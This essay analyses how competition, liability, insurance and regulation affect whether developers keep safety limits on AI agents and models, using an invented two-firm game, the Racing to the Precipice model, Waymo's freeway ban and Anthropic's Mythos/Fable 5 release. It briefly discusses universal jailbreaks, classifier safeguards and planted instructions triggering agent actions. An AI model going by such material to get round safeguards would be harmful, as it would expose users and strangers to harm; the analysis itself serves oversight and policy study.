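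Downloads are a rough measure of use, because someone can install a server without an agent ever calling its tools. Stein also counts each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has two reading tools and three action tools, 100 downloads count as 200 reading uses and 300 action uses, even if everyone who installed it only wanted to read. The figures leave out private and remotely hosted servers, and may mostly reflect what programmers are trying out.

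A growing share of action tools doesn't prove that anyone removed a safeguard. A developer might give an agent its first calendar tool and still require approval for every new event. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of practitioners restricted their deployed agents, typically allowing no more than ten steps before a person intervened. There is strong evidence that agents can do more, but much weaker evidence that developers are abandoning limits they once chose.

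### Why developers narrow their agents

Developers often limit an agent to make it work better. *The Perils of Agency* interviewed 35 people from IBM, 15 of whom had made their agents more predictable with fixed steps, responses or output formats. Seven required people to confirm or revise what the agent did, and five gave their agents easier goals.

When interviewers asked developers which risks they prioritized, 14 named those that would make the agent worse at its task, and 13 named those that would put users off. Eleven mentioned the consequences of breaking regulations, and nine mentioned clients' concerns or other business objectives. These counts only cover what came up in conversation, but they suggest that developers pay more attention to a risk when it threatens the product.

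Twelve developers described a trade-off between limiting an agent to reduce risk and preserving its performance. One said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Twenty-two developers mentioned that safeguards of all kinds meant more engineering work, and nine had put off such work because of time pressure.

If a team gives its agent a fixed workflow because the model makes too many mistakes, a better model removes the reason for the workflow. But the workflow may also have kept planted instructions from triggering other actions, and the team could lose that protection without deciding to. A limit adopted to satisfy a regulator or a client will probably last longer.

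IBM had an AI ethics board at the time, and the study recruited people who had already worked on the risks of agents, so developers elsewhere may well be less careful.

### Two firms and one limit

Competition can make firms drop a limit even if all of them would prefer to keep it. In an invented example, two firms sell email assistants that ask the user before sending anything, and each firm makes £10 million a year. If one firm removes the approval step, its product becomes more convenient and it takes £6 million of profit from the other. It loses £3 million to refunds and repairs after the assistant's mistakes, but still ends up £3 million better off.

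The table gives one firm's yearly profit:

| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the limit | £10m | £4m |
| Firm drops the limit | £13m | £7m |

Whatever the rival does, the firm makes £3 million more by dropping the limit. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop it and make £7 million each, having paid for the accidents without taking any customers from each other.

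Suppose each unrestricted assistant also does £5 million of harm to strangers, for instance by leaking their data. Without liability, the firms can ignore this harm. If a court makes each firm pay for the harm it causes, a firm that drops the limit earns £8 million if its rival keeps the limit and £2 million if its rival drops it too. A firm that keeps the limit earns £10 million and £4 million in the same two cases, so both firms keep it.

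But liability works only if victims can show who harmed them. If they succeed half the time, a firm expects to pay £2.5 million, less than the £3 million it gains by dropping the limit, so both firms drop it again. This is a real weakness with AI agents, because someone whose data turns up for sale may never learn which assistant leaked it.

A common rule requiring the approval step would also keep both firms at £10 million. Each would be £3 million better off than if both had dropped the limit, so they have good reason to ask for the rule. Like liability, the rule needs enforcement, because a £10 million fine with a one-in-four chance of detection costs a violator only £2.5 million on average. The rule also fails if a third firm outside the regulator's reach can sell to the same customers.

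### A race between teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a more extreme contest, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

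A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if that team wins, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

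(ε/µ) · s · e = ε/n, so s = µ/(e·n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race to build the first powerful AI, in which a team that takes fewer precautions is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a level of µ/(ne), or 1 if that comes to more than 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is how much each team minds a rival winning (at e = 1, as much as a disaster), and µ is how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions in deciding who wins. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

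The model's most surprising result is that more information makes the race more dangerous. These are the chances of disaster that its formulas give:

| Teams | µ | e | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
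| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. In the first row, a leader ahead by 1 or more takes every precaution. If it leads by only 0.2, it cuts its safety to 0.2 to stay in front, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Teams that don't know how close the race is can't react to a near tie.

Keeping teams ignorant of every team's capability, including their own, is never more dangerous than giving them some or all of that information. Letting each team know only its own capability can be more dangerous than making every team's capability public, as in the last row, where enmity is low and capability differs little between teams. Adding teams also usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely. In that case only weak teams take risks,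 and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

A market for email assistants is much less extreme than this race, because the firm with the second-best product still has customers. The model also treats safety purely as a delay, whereas IBM's developers found that some limits made their agents more reliable. Its warning about information applies only to capability. Publishing how close two companies are might tempt both to cut corners, but a regulator can't enforce a common rule without knowing whether each company has kept its limits.

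### Buyers, insurers and regulators

Buyers can protect a limit by refusing to buy products without it. If dropping the approval step wins the firm £6 million of its rival's profit but drives away cautious customers worth £4 million, the firm ends up with £9 million instead of £10 million. An IBM developer prioritised keeping personal data away from outside tools because clients always worried about it. But buyers mostly protect their own interests, and strangers whose messages an assistant reads can't put pressure on the firm by cancelling a contract.

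Insurers can encourage firms to keep a limit by charging more for products without it. An insurer that expects an unrestricted assistant to cause £5 million of claims could add that amount to the firm's premium, which would give the firm the same incentive to keep the limit as full liability would. The insurer needs enough past claims to compare the risks of the two products. If it instead covers the £3 million of refunds and repairs for a flat premium, the firm's gain from dropping the limit doubles to £6 million.

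The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, works more like the common rule in the game. It requires makers to take safety measures in much the same order as ISO 12100. If a machine's behaviour can change as it learns, its control system has to keep it within the task and space the maker defined. A robot maker therefore can't win European customers by leaving these limits out, and standards such as ISO 10218 give it a way to show that the limits work. The regulation doesn't cover an email agent, which isn't a machine or part of one.

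California has comparable rules for driverless cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speed, and the weather it drives in, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Makers of ordinary-sized cars must complete 50,000 miles of tests with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to run a commercial service. This testing requirement prevents the most reckless kind of race, but 50,000 miles without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that failures happen less often than about once every 17,000 miles. So the companies must also present a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

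### Waymo's move onto freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, kept its public service off freeways for years. In January 2024 it began driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, for employees only (Waymo, *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing*, 2024). The company said the trip from the airport to northern Scottsdale could be 50% faster by freeway, so the limit made some trips much slower.

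On 12 November 2025, Waymo opened freeway trips to some paying riders in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Waymo had tested these trips with employees and their guests for more than a year, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025). Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) also cites millions of freeway miles and close work with safety officials, but gives no rate of crashes or other failures on freeways.

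Waymo had a commercial reason to launch driverless robotaxis on freeways. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on Freeways in First for US* (2025) says the launch made Waymo better able to compete with taxis and ride-hailing companies. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is a rival, had claimed in August 2025 that Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways, according to International Business Times UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways*. But Waymo had already been driving its employees on freeways for 19 months, so his claim didn't prompt it to start.

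Waymo's cars then had trouble with roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026 in which the cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles, and began returning to freeways on 25 June with improved software.

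The improvement wasn't enough. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were controlling traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides everywhere the same day. Waymo said the November construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

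*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's claim that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would have had. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, cautions that the software and vehicles changed constantly over those miles. The total is also weak evidence of how a car responds to a closed freeway lane.

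Waymo loosened the limit in stages, but this didn't reveal the problem until paying riders were on board. The company could still restore the limit across its whole fleet within a day because it owns the cars and controls where they go.

### From Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic made a similar change much faster with a limit on who could use a model. On 7 April 2026, it released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The model was so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic thought the software industry needed time to prepare. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) notes that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

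Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It kept a second version, Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). *Behold Mythos!* describes the two models as identical, except that Fable 5 doesn't respond to prompts about security, biology, chemistry or distillation (training one model on another's answers), and gives worse answers about building cutting-edge AI. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead answers requests in sensitive areas such as security or biology.

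Anthropic replaced a firm limit with a probabilistic safeguard. Strangers couldn't use the model at all under the April arrangement, but anyone has been able to use it since June, and software has to recognise each dangerous request.

According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic said that at least 95% of early sessions never switched to the weaker model, which suggests that the safeguard has little effect on most users. Anthropic also said that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because if such a method took 2,000 hours to find on average, testers would still have about a 61% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. An attacker may also need only a narrower method that works on one kind of request.

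Anthropic can tighten its safeguards quickly because the model runs on computers it controls. But it can't take back anything an attacker has already learned from the model about a flaw in a bank's software. Waymo's mistakes were also easier to notice, because people can see a car in a construction zone, while someone who gets a dangerous answer has good reason to keep quiet about it.

It is hard to tell how much competition influenced the timing. Anthropic said Fable 5 outscored OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models on every benchmark, so each week of delay would have cost it sales. But the nine weeks gave software makers time to fix flaws and Anthropic time to test its safeguards.

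Companies sometimes accept a visible loss in performance. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement over that model.

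Strictly speaking, Moonshot restricted the information the model contains, not what the model can do. That makes sense for a model anyone can download, because users control the software around it and could remove any limits placed there. This is only one example, and Moonshot gave up fairly little. It might have decided differently if the restriction had meant falling behind its rivals.

### When a better safeguard replaces a limit

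Dropping a limit can be reasonable if something else prevents most of the same harm, and the limit may even have been the weaker safeguard. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Code's auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, so replacing routine human approvals with auto mode's classifier made users both safer and faster.

Keeping a limit can also cause harm. When Waymo's cars stay off the freeway, some of their passengers presumably travel with human drivers instead. If those drivers would cause ten injuries a year, and Waymo's 82% reduction held on freeways, its cars would cause about two, so the ban would lead to about eight extra injuries a year. It would still be justified if it prevented more than that in construction zones. However, the ban would shift risk from road workers, who can't choose which cars come towards them, to passengers, who can choose how they travel.

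Companies' profits are a poor guide to whether a new safeguard is good enough. Suppose the two firms' assistants become so useful without the approval step that their combined profit, before the cost of accidents, rises from £20 million to £30 million. The table compares what happens if both firms drop the limit, first with no other protection and then with a classifier that prevents four in five accidents:

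| | Profit of each firm | Harm to strangers | Total profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the limit | £10m | £0 | £20m |
| Both drop it, no classifier | £12m | £10m | £14m |
| Both drop it, with a classifier | £14.4m | £2m | £26.8m |

Dropping the approval step does more harm than good without the classifier, but if the classifier is in place, a rule that kept the step would waste £6.8 million a year. Both firms make more money than before whether or not they have the classifier, so their enthusiasm for dropping the step is not evidence that the classifier works. A regulator or an independent tester would have to measure how many accidents the classifier prevents, ideally while the firms could still bring the approval step back.
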